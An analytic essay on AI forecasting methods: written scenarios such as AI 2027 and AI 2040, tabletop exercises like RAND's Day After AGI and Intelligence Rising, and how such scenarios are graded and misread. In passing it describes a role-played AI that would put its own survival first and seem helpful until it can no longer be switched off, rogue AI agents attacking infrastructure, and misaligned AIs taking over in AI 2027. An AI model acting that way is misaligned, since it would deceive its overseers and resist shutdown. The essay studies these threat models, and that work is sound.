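Writing a plan out in order can expose contradictions. While working on *AI 2040*, its authors often wrote up an idea they liked, found that it conflicted with another part of the plan, and had to choose between the two. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) argues that rival proposals are harder to judge because nobody has worked them out publicly in as much depth.

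The method also draws attention to timing. In *AI 2027*, China's spies think they can probably steal an OpenBrain model only once, since the company will tighten its security afterwards. They can take Agent-1 in 2026 or wait for a better model and risk being locked out. They wait and steal Agent-2. An estimate of the chance that China steals a model by 2027 would not show this trade-off, or show that a company needs strong security before it builds the model most worth stealing.

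Experts can also check the details of a scenario. AI 2027 describes thieves copying a model, a file of about 3 terabytes, in pieces from 25 servers. At just under a gigabyte a second, each piece takes about two minutes to leave the data centre. A security specialist who thinks the theft would fail can say at which step.

However, an early choice can shape the rest of the scenario. In March 2027, OpenBrain lets Agent-3 think in long lists of numbers instead of English, which makes its reasoning much harder for people to read. *AI 2027* acknowledges in a note that AIs might still be thinking in mostly honest English at that stage, which would make its story considerably more optimistic. In *AI 2040*, companies keep the reasoning readable because the deal has removed the pressure to race. If the reasoning would have stayed readable without the deal, comparing the two scenarios gives the deal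 too much credit.

Early choices are also hard to change. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2027 to 2028 before *AI 2027* came out. The team considered setting the story a year later but decided that the change would take a lot of time and hardly affect the story's implications.

Krier complained that it isn't very hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. The authors replied that doing so coherently is very difficult. Both may be right, because the need for consistency rules out many stories but can still leave several with very different endings. The authors accepted another of his criticisms, that scenarios like theirs blur predictions and recommendations, and said they wished they had done better.

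All four main authors of *AI 2027* were also among the six authors of *AI 2040*. Their reviewers included sceptics such as Gary Marcus, but reviewers can only suggest changes. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that many of the authors had different intuitions about secret AI projects. A story can show only one outcome, so it can't give each person's estimate separately as a table of forecasts can.

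A small group can also overlook people and technologies outside its field. Until spring 2027, one American company (OpenBrain), the White House and China's leaders make most of the important decisions in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind and have little effect on the plot. Several readers of *AI 2040* asked why ten years of powerful AI did not lead to major advances in brain implants or genetic enhancement. One author replied that he would probably have written a different scenario if he had expected brain implants to make people much more intelligent. Another said the team had considered many technologies but had no doubt missed some important ones.

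Scenarios by people with different views would help show which parts of a story depend on who wrote it. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for any high-quality alternative to *AI 2027*, and Larsen has asked for detailed scenarios of plans that compete with Plan A. If writers who disagree about AI keep running into the same problem, such as the difficulty of regulating algorithms, the problem probably doesn't come from one team's assumptions.

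## Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, different people decide what each government and company does, and each person has to react to moves that somebody else chose, whereas in a written scenario the same writers make all the decisions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) argues that the method suits problems in which the outcome depends on several parties' decisions and nobody can list everything the parties might do.

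RAND used its "Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation before adapting them to information warfare. According to its report *Strategic Information Warfare*, RAND ran an exercise about an imagined crisis between the United States and Iran six times in the first half of 1995, refining it along the way. It now uses the same format for AI.

### Three designs

The AI Futures Project's exercise follows the months after an American company builds a superhuman coder. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a later version that starts in January 2028. Participants play the American government, China, the press and public, an AI company's leaders and safety team, and the AIs. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and settles disputed actions,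 rolling dice when the result is uncertain.

A player's aims can conflict with everyone else's. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing an AI whose values depended on a dice roll. His AI turned out not to be evil, but it would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. An AI like that has good reason to seem helpful until people can no longer switch it off.

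In RAND's Day After AGI series, the players are all on the same side. They usually act as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and the facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss it and recommend a response. They then play a second turn in the same way, usually with the crisis having got worse.

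*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews four years of running the game Intelligence Rising. Four teams compete as the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has its own conditions for winning, such as gaining enough military or cyber power, and in some outcomes everyone loses.

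Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions of Day After AGI by October 2025, covering nine scenarios, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. The three designs compare as follows:

| | AI Futures Project | Day After AGI | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual number of players | 8–14 | 10–16 | 8–12 |
| Length of a session | 4 hours | 2 hours | 4 to 5 hours |
| Sessions | More than 30 | Hundreds | 43 from September 2020 to July 2024 |
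| What determines the next situation | Players' actions, the facilitator and dice | A script | Players' actions, written rules, the facilitator and dice |

Each session ends with a discussion. In early versions of Intelligence Rising, the facilitator revealed the secret events of the game, and players said how well they had met their aims and which rulings they disagreed with. RAND's facilitators ask players what they now think of their first advice, and sometimes what the government could have done before the crisis. Analysts then compare the notes from several groups that faced the same scenario.

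### How one turn changes the next

A turn of Intelligence Rising covers two years. Late in the game, Alphabet often leads in AI research while China leads in cyber power. The teams negotiate first, and Alphabet might promise not to build more capable AI until safety research has caught up.

Each team then chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, without knowing what the others have chosen. Alphabet secretly puts most of its effort into more capable AI. The American government offers more visas to AI researchers and uses its other action on the coming election. China tries to hack Alphabet, with Tencent's help.

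The facilitator weighs the attackers' cyber power against Alphabet's defences, rolls dice and rules that the attack succeeds. In the next turn, Tencent can build on Alphabet's research, and China knows that Alphabet broke its promise. Alphabet still thinks it is well ahead. The American government does not know about the secret project or the theft, so it may spend the turn defending an agreement that has already failed.

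The government could instead have used its second action to pool its cyber power with Alphabet's. That would have made the attack less likely to succeed, and China might have started the next turn far behind and had to choose between negotiating and attacking more openly.

RAND writes its second turn in advance, so the players' advice doesn't change what happens in it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, every group learns that the attackers were AI agents acting on their own, which have since spread around the world and started taking over factories. A group that had advised confronting China would now need China's help.

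### How the meaning of AGI changed the advice

In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion trying to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks for government support. RAND ran this scenario six times. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI.

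Some definitions of AGI require only that it match people at every intellectual task, while others focus on its ability to become superhuman quickly. A country that gets AGI a few months late may be able to catch up if AGI only matches people. But if it quickly becomes superhuman, the first country to build it could pull away, leaving its rivals very little time to respond.

Participants who thought the first country would gain such an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. How large and lasting participants expected the advantage to be also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

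Participants also disagreed about which danger was worse. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those who worried most about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Agreeing on a definition beforehand would therefore remove only part of the disagreement, though it would stop officials from arguing about how fast to act when they were picturing different technologies.

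### Conflicting plans and missing powers

In all four sessions of Robot Insurgency, the players argued about who had carried out the attack. If China was responsible, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt further moves, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they might need a broad coalition that included China. If it was an AI, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. The government could not prepare to fight China while asking for its close cooperation.

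Each of these plans might look sensible if written up separately. Because the players had to choose one before they knew who was responsible, they looked for measures that would help in every case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. They also wanted a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI, which would work much better if the two governments set it up before a crisis.

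Players in every session wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, but they thought the American government had little ability to do so. Private companies own and operate most of the systems, and some of the manufacturers are abroad. Players in one session also noticed that their response relied on coordinating with companies and allies over communications networks that the AI would probably have compromised.

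Some players suggested encouraging the public to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery. The groups that discussed this didn't reach agreement. An exercise can bring up an option like this without showing whether it is a good one.

European officials found similar gaps. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government funding. The officials had no agreed threshold for calling this a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on the developer's assessment of the risk, and acting against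 the company would have meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product.

In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with open weights and few safeguards, so the officials could no longer control the threat by pressuring FlowGPT's developer. A plan that depends on one company's cooperation can therefore fail even if the company does everything the government asks.

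The needs that players identify also depend on the crisis they have just played through. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. That may be a good investment, but people who have just spent two hours on a pandemic scenario are likely to favor it, and they didn't have to compare it with protection against cyberattacks.

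A stronger test would be to give some groups the capability that earlier players asked for and see whether those groups manage the crisis better. Smith and colleagues suggest doing this in future sessions, for example by letting players quickly find out who carried out the attack.

### Patterns across many games

In Intelligence Rising, teams often steal one another's AI models or research, and in quite a few games losing teams have attacked the leader to stop it from building transformative AI. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one team usually broke the agreement. No team delayed deploying transformative AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

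These frequencies are not the real-world probabilities of the same events. In about a third of recent games, China used force to take over Taiwan's advanced chip factories. That figure depends on how strong the designers made each country, how the facilitator ruled on military actions and how the players imagined China's leaders. Running another thousand games with the same rules and similar players would make the figure more precise, but the figure could still be far from the real chance of an invasion.

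Some findings follow largely from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that companies' progress outpaced governments' ability to regulate it in most games, but they had designed the game so that this would happen unless governments acted early. They also found that China could take over its AI companies more easily than the United States could take over its own, but the facilitator made American attempts pass extra checks, which represented opposition from Congress or the courts. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the games don't provide independent evidence for them.

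The players' refusal to delay deployment is more informative, because the rules allowed a delay and many of them knew about the risks. Even so, it is easier to risk humanity's future in a game than in reality. The finding is best treated as a warning that competition may lead people to set aside their concerns about safety, especially in the last stages of a race.

The AI Futures Project's exercise has the same problem. Most sessions end with superintelligence, every session has included cyberattacks, and a few have led to a third world war. But the sessions begin with the race already well under way, so their outcomes are weak evidence of how likely the world is to reach that point.

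### Who plays and who decides

Facilitators influence results most in open-ended games, because they have to decide on the spot whether an unexpected action works. All the findings about Intelligence Rising come from three facilitators who helped design the game and wrote the paper about it. They regularly exchanged lessons, so their impressions were not independent. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games.

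The designers had also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be, partly to convince players that it could come sooner than those players thought. Progress since then has been surprisingly close to the game's pace. But players who left an early session expecting rapid progress had taken that view from the designers and had not discovered it through play.

The players were also an unusual group. They tended to be young, well educated and already interested in AI. All five conference games took place at effective altruism events, where concern about AI risk is common. Of the 35 games held at least partly in person, 34 were in Europe or the United States.

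Players in the role of the Chinese government tended to put more effort into safety, and the facilitators became more accepting of the idea that China might win an AI race. However, many of the players were less comfortable portraying Chinese leaders than Western ones. Their choices may show how Europeans and Americans imagine a cautious Chinese government, which is weak evidence about what the real one would do.

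RAND recruits more people with government experience, but the mix varies by session. Of the 50 participants in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. All 11 people in one session had worked in government, but only one of the 12 in another had. RAND chose many of the officials because they already worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, so a real crisis meeting would probably include more people who knew little about the subject.

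Even real officials may behave differently in an exercise, because they don't have to face voters or defend a decision in court, and they can't spend the night consulting their staff. An exercise is therefore better at showing whether a department has the powers it needs than at predicting whether its head would dare to use them.

### Can role-play predict real decisions?

Some experimental evidence indicates that role-play can predict what people do in conflicts. In a 2002 study, the forecasting researcher Kesten Green gave participants descriptions of six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, and compared their predictions with what had happened. People using their unaided judgement were right 28% of the time, and experts in game theory 37%. When groups acted out the conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time.

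Interaction between players seems important. Avin and colleagues cite later work by Green and others in which both experts and novices predicted poorly when they only imagined themselves in the other person's position. People who played the roles and responded to one another did much better. One person can't easily work out how several opponents will react to each other, and an exercise divides that work among people who each have a reason to defend one side.

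The conflicts Green used were much simpler than a race to build AGI. Each had a few parties with known positions, and participants predicted one decision from a short list of possible outcomes. An AI exercise may involve dozens of decisions about technology that doesn't exist yet, and no one knows how to play a superhuman AI realistically. Errors also accumulate. If a story depended on four separate decisions and role-players had a 64% chance of predicting each one, they would get all four right only about 17% of the time. That would be far better than the 0.6% implied by unaided judgement, but still a poor basis for expecting a particular sequence of events.

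The evidence applies best to a single, well-defined negotiation, such as whether the United States and China would accept a specific rule for inspecting data centres. Several groups could role-play the same negotiation while other people predicted its result without role-play. Organisers could first try this on AI disputes that will be settled within a year, to test whether Green's results hold for AI.

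## How probable a detailed scenario is, and how to grade it

In a written scenario, as in a role-played one, small doubts about each step compound, so a writer can be confident about every step and still expect the whole story to be wrong. If a story has ten steps, and each is 90% likely given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9^10, or 35%. With twenty such steps, it is 12%.

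The calculation only works if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, because events in a scenario usually share causes. Suppose ten predictions about 2027 each have a 50% chance. If they were independent, the chance of all ten coming true would be about 0.1%. But suppose they all depend on whether AI improves quickly, which is itself 50% likely. If it does, each prediction has a 95% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 5% chance. Each prediction still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is now 0.5 × 0.95^10, or about 30%.

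People who estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones can still end up with a figure that is too low. It is hard to fully imagine that nine surprising things have already happened, and people who don't will doubt the tenth too much. Splitting the story into more steps then lowers the estimate further. The estimate also covers only one route to the outcome. If China could steal a model from any of several companies, a theft from one of them is more likely than the particular theft in the story.

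### Why the most likely story is unlikely

A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a reader's review of the scenario's first six months, describes an image in which each pixel independently has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white. The single most likely image is completely black. But with only 100 pixels, its probability is about 1 in 10^29, and nearly every image will be roughly half white.

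A scenario that always continues with the most likely next event is like the black image. In his interview with AXRP, Lifland imagined a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary. The best guess for any one month is that nothing extraordinary happens, so a writer who always follows it never includes such an event. Yet the chance of at least one over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%. Lifland thought *AI 2027* should probably have had more extraordinary events, although critics could then have pointed out that each one was very unlikely.

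A scenario that always follows the most likely outcome also moves too fast. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, calls AI 2027 unrealistically smooth. A war or a new law could delay AI by much more than a lucky breakthrough could speed it up. MIRI therefore put the median date for loss of human control at about 2030 or 2031, even though it considered a story ending in late 2027 more likely than any other single story.

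The effect can be large even with a few steps. Suppose a project has five stages, and each has a 50% chance of taking 3 months, a 30% chance of taking 6 and a 20% chance of taking 12. A writer who gives every stage its most likely length will show the project finishing in 15 months. The chance of finishing that soon is 3%, and the median is 27 months.

### The objection to *AI 2027* and the reply

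Adding detail makes a scenario less likely but can also make it more convincing. Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called the story "undeniably vivid" and compared some passages to a thriller. Exact months and exact numbers of AI copies can also make the authors seem more certain than they were.

Lifland replies that on the main points (timing, misalignment and government involvement), the team tried to write what they thought most likely. They then filled in details that they expected to be wrong, because a specific guess gives readers something to disagree with. The real future will also contain many details that nobody would have thought likely beforehand.

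Which outcome is "most likely" can depend on how a writer divides up the possibilities. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an AI is well aligned, and a 10% chance of each of six different harmful goals. Alignment is the most likely item on the list, but misalignment is more likely overall, at 60%. One author explained in the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027* that the team had faced this problem, and that they first decided whether the AI would be misaligned and only then chose a specific goal.

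The reply works for details that the conclusion doesn't depend on. In the "race" ending, AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. Lifland considers that outcome overdetermined once misaligned AIs run everything, so he would expect much the same result without the weapon. But the conclusion depends on AI automating its own research quickly, on the resulting AIs being misaligned, and on people giving them power anyway. A critic who gave each of these three claims a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of all three at 22%, however many other details the story had.

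A scenario can be useful even if its events never happen. AI 2027 has a hopeful ending that depends on luck, because its fictional company, OpenBrain, has little time to check whether its alignment improvements worked. Its authors tried for some time to write a hopeful ending that would still work if solving alignment took more than the two or three months gained by slowing down, but they couldn't find one with realistic geopolitics. Their failure is a reason to worry about short leads over China, even if no company ever resembles OpenBrain.

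### Grading by speed

One remedy for the black-pixel problem is to forecast a summary quantity, such as the number of breakthroughs by a certain date, instead of an exact sequence of events. The AI Futures Project grades *AI 2027* in a similar way. It checks whether events are roughly following the scenario and, if they are, estimates their speed relative to it, which it calls a pace multiplier. If a measure reaches some level after 20 months, and the scenario had it getting there after 13, the pace multiplier is 13/20, or 0.65x.

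In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo used data up to the end of 2025 to grade the scenario's early predictions. The overall pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* was about 0.65x, but the individual results varied widely:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
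| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Largest training run | Larger than any before it | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5's, from February 2025 |

They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. AI agents did appear in 2025, impressed people in demonstrations and often failed in practice. But the leading American companies were within about two months of one another, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind. Some predictions were hard to grade. For example, the scenario said that chatbots would no longer have spontaneous incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. They weren't sure whether to count an incident in July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked it.

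A pace multiplier can be turned into a date. In the scenario, takeoff runs from full automation of coding in January 2027 to superintelligence in December. Those points are 21 and 33 months after the story begins in April 2025. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so takeoff would run from December 2027 to June 2029. The team raised its estimate to about 0.75x in July, and Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 0.7x to 0.9x in August. The same calculation gives these dates:

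| Estimate | Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 0.65x | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| July 2026 | 0.75x | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| August 2026, low end | 0.7x | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| August 2026, high end | 0.9x | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The calculation assumes the same pace throughout, so at 0.65x the takeoff itself also stretches from 12 months to about 18. In February, the team used the AI Futures Model to account for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff, and put takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In August, Kokotajlo gave the pace estimate little independent weight, moving his Automated Coder forecast one month earlier because of it.

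The early predictions in *AI 2027* hardly test the later ones. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts described the scenario as two stories, one in which AI improves steadily until early 2027 and another in which it suddenly takes over most office work. Someone who expects steady progress and no takeoff would have predicted much the same 2025 results as those in the scenario. If those results were 80% likely under both views, seeing them come true should not change anyone's mind about which view is right. Lifland expects some evidence to distinguish the two views before AI takes over AI research, but he thinks interpreting it will require care.

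### What goes into the average

The February figure also depended on how the authors combined the results. Averaging within each category of prediction and then across categories gave 58% to 66%, depending on the type of average. Weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. This was higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

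Suppose those seven predictions about computing power averaged 0.9x and the other eight averaged 0.62x, so that the mean of all 15 was 0.75x. If the other eight fell into five categories that also averaged 0.62x, averaging by category would lower the mean to 0.67x, because computing power would be only one category in six. The authors preferred to average by category because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. That is a good reason, and another is that related predictions tend to be right or wrong together. But weighting every category equally is no more obviously correct than weighting every prediction equally, since some categories matter much more to takeoff than others.

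Second Thoughts argued that the most important measure is uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, which had a pace of only 17%. Revenue and valuation together scored 80%, and Lifland explained that this was an average of valuation, at 44%, and revenue, which was ahead of schedule. By spring 2026, valuations had roughly caught up.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the uplift figure looks worse than it is. A METR study published after *AI 2027* found that AI tools slowed programmers down, and they then concluded that uplift in early 2025 had been lower than they thought. One of them told a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that their estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025. Uplift had grown considerably during the year but had only reached the scenario's starting level, so almost none of the growth counted toward the figure.

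If uplift stays about nine months behind the story, takeoff begins in about October 2027. Dividing by the pace multiplier of 0.17 puts it in 2035. A pace multiplier treats every gap as a difference in speed, but most of this one came from a mistaken starting point. The critic was still right that the measure is important, because the feedback loop depends on how much AI is helping.

The result for time horizons depended on which curve counted as the prediction. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve in the team's original graph. The scenario did much worse on real work. According to Naam, it overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI could do by a factor of more than 100, which is almost seven doublings, or more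 than two years of progress if the length doubles every four months.

### Who does the grading

The authors chose the measures, estimated the values that nobody can observe directly, and graded themselves. There is no sign that they simply wanted a good result, since they published their spreadsheet and gave themselves a poor mark on uplift. But they still had choices to make after seeing the results.

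The AI Futures Project's biggest error in August was on a survey measure of public concern about AI, which had not risen as predicted. The team wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. A commenter on the update by Lifland and colleagues replied that the team mostly hears from people who already care about AI, so he trusted the survey more. One author agreed that outsiders should trust the survey more if they knew nothing else. He also suggested that perhaps the team should have left the measure out, because public awareness doesn't make AI improve faster. Leaving out such measures is a sensible rule for forecasting takeoff, but it would have been more convincing if the team had adopted it before the prediction failed.

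The August grading also left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 computing predictions, most of which had been on schedule. Some of the rise from February could therefore come from the change in measures, although the first omission would tend to raise the result and the second to lower it.

Outside graders have made different choices. *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded in October 2025 that the scenario's August predictions had come true weeks late. It counted Claude Sonnet 4.5's 82% score on SWE-bench, which the model got by making several attempts at each problem and picking the best. A commenter objected that such scores might not count, and that progress was at least a third slower than predicted even if they did. Its author accepted that progress was about 25% slower, since it had taken five months instead of four. If that continued,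 events predicted for January 2027 would happen around June.

They also disagreed about the computer-use test OSWorld, because its makers had revised it since the prediction. The revision raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 28% to 36% but lowered that of OpenAI's Operator from 38% to 31%, so nobody could convert the predicted 65% on the old test into an exact score on the new one.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by an AI consultant with no connection to the scenario's authors, follows 53 predictions from *AI 2027*. In April 2026 it rated 27 of them confirmed, ahead or on track, 13 "emerging", four behind and nine too early to test. The 27 make up 61% of the 44 that could be tested. The tracker isn't fully independent, since it uses the AI Futures Project's own grading as one of its reference points. Its author also decided what counted as a prediction.

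He noticed that most of the predicted capabilities came later than predicted, but several of the risks came earlier. An average pace would hide this difference. In the story, an AI with exceptional hacking ability appears in early 2027, but Anthropic reported about a year earlier that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.

### Ahead on acceleration

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project concluded that an important part of the *AI 2027* scenario was happening early. Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. The scenario reaches that level about five months later, in April 2027. Anthropic got there 19 months after the scenario's start instead of 24, or at 1.26 times the scenario's pace.

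Applying that pace to the whole scenario would wrongly put the start of takeoff in August 2026, since companies still needed their human engineers in November. The speed-up from AI had come early, but without the full automation of coding that accompanies it in the scenario.

Uplift had been far behind most other measures in the August grading. The change probably comes more from new evidence than from three months of progress, because METR had seen internal data that the August graders had not. The new estimate could also be wrong. At the bottom of METR's range, AI would be speeding up progress by only about 1.24x, and the five-month lead would disappear. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration but left open how much came from AI. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's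 No Time*, agreed that timelines should get shorter but still put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

A scenario can be early on one measure and late on another because it sets dates for many processes that can move independently. Research at Anthropic, for example, can speed up whether or not the public worries about AI or China changes its policy. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders bring the country's AI developers together in mid-2026 and give them much more computing power. As far as the AI Futures Project could tell in August, nothing like that had happened.

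When events come in a different order, their consequences can change. By this point in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has protected itself against criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The AI Futures Project doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that standard. If powerful AI arrives before good security, models will be easier to steal than they are in the scenario. A planner who changes only the scenario's speed would miss this risk.

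### *What 2026 Looks Like* and *Situational Awareness*

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from August 2021, can now be checked almost to its end. Besides the predictions about training costs and models that reason before answering, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some that were right about the event but wrong about the date. The scenario had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI first beating people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. The scenario also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen.

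Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was too slow, since the two dated events happened in less than half the time he had predicted. *AI 2027* was mostly too fast, so it would have been a mistake to apply a pace multiplier from the 2021 scenario to it.

Scott Alexander, who wrote that list, is also a co-author of *AI 2027*. An outside reviewer, in Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027*, called the 2021 forecast "shockingly accurate", but gave this as an overall impression rather than a score. People remember the forecast because it did well, and have forgotten many others from the same year. Kokotajlo has said that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought it seemed about right when he wrote it. If so, part of his achievement was publishing what well-informed people already believed. He also considers *AI 2027* a harder test, because the 2021 scenario stopped before AI took over AI research.

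Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The 165-page essay is an argument rather than a month-by-month story, but it makes many dated predictions, including AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and an AI arms race between the United States and China. In *How did Leo do?*, Harris (2026) had Claude check the essay's main claims against evidence up to March 2026 and had Gemini look for mistakes in the analysis.

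The clearest miss Harris found was on revenue. Aschenbrenner had predicted a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the highest estimate in March was $60 billion. A commenter thought the grade was too harsh because the deadline was still months away. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in July, so the prediction was almost exactly right if it was about combined revenue. A grade given a few months before the deadline can be badly misleading when a quantity is growing this fast.

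The first version of the evaluation covered China only briefly, although the arms race is central to the essay. Harris added a section on China after a reader pointed this out. The reader saw no arms race, since Chinese developers mostly copied American models and there was no known state theft of a model. Another commenter thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive than in 2024, which partly supports Aschenbrenner, but he saw little sign of a national push. Beijing had even discouraged imports of advanced American chips.

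Another commenter on *How did Leo do?* keeps a running scorecard. He rated three predictions on track (AI's abilities, investment and the growth of computing power) and left two open (AGI by 2027 and an American government AGI project). He marked only one wrong, the prediction that freely available models would fall behind, because Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the best closed models. He wondered whether "wrong" was too strong, since some of the Chinese models had been trained on the outputs of closed ones.

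*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* were both fairly accurate about money and computing power, and both predicted a stronger response from the Chinese government than has occurred so far. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both came from OpenAI, so their agreement about China was weak evidence even before it turned out to be premature. Without a comparable scenario by someone who expected slower progress, it is hard to tell whether these authors predicted the last few years better than a sceptic would have.

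## How readers understand and use scenarios

Most readers judge a scenario by how plausible it feels as a whole rather than by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Psychologists have found that a detailed, easily imagined story can feel more probable than it is. Many people also remembered the year in the title of *AI 2027* but forgot the uncertainty around it.

### Stories and judgements of probability

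In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way for the first to happen. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, and they seem to have judged how plausible the story was instead of how probable the events were.

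Students made the same mistake about natural disasters. On average, they gave a probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California. Tversky and Kahneman reported both results in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983).

Each person in these two experiments saw only one version, but people often make the error even when they see both. In the best-known case, 85% of 142 students thought that Linda, a woman described as politically active, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. But when Klaus Fiedler repeated the Linda problem in 1988, the error rate fell from 91% to 22% if he asked how many out of 100 such women would fit each description. Asking readers in how many of 100 possible futures a scenario's events would occur might also reduce the error.

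Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll had some people imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others imagine Gerald Ford winning, and each group was more likely to predict the result it had imagined. In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported testing whether imagining an outcome also changes behaviour. They told some homeowners about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying them. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second.

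Imagining an outcome can make it seem more or less likely, depending on how easy it is to picture. In a 1985 study, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a disease. Those given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those given vague ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. A scenario about spies, committees and company rivalries may therefore seem more probable than one about machines whose behaviour is hard to picture, regardless of which is actually more likely.

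In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to estimate the probabilities of different futures for Canada, where Quebec might secede, and for Japan. The experts then worked through scenarios of how various outcomes could come about. They raised their estimates for many outcomes without lowering the others to match, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one. Experts who drew on many different ideas, usually the better forecasters, were the most affected, perhaps because they found it easier to imagine each scenario.

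Breaking an event into parts can have this effect even without a story. In an experiment Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, students estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Other students estimated 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for all other natural causes, a total of 73%. Someone who has worked through several scenarios can at least check whether their probabilities add up to more than 100% and scale them down if they do.

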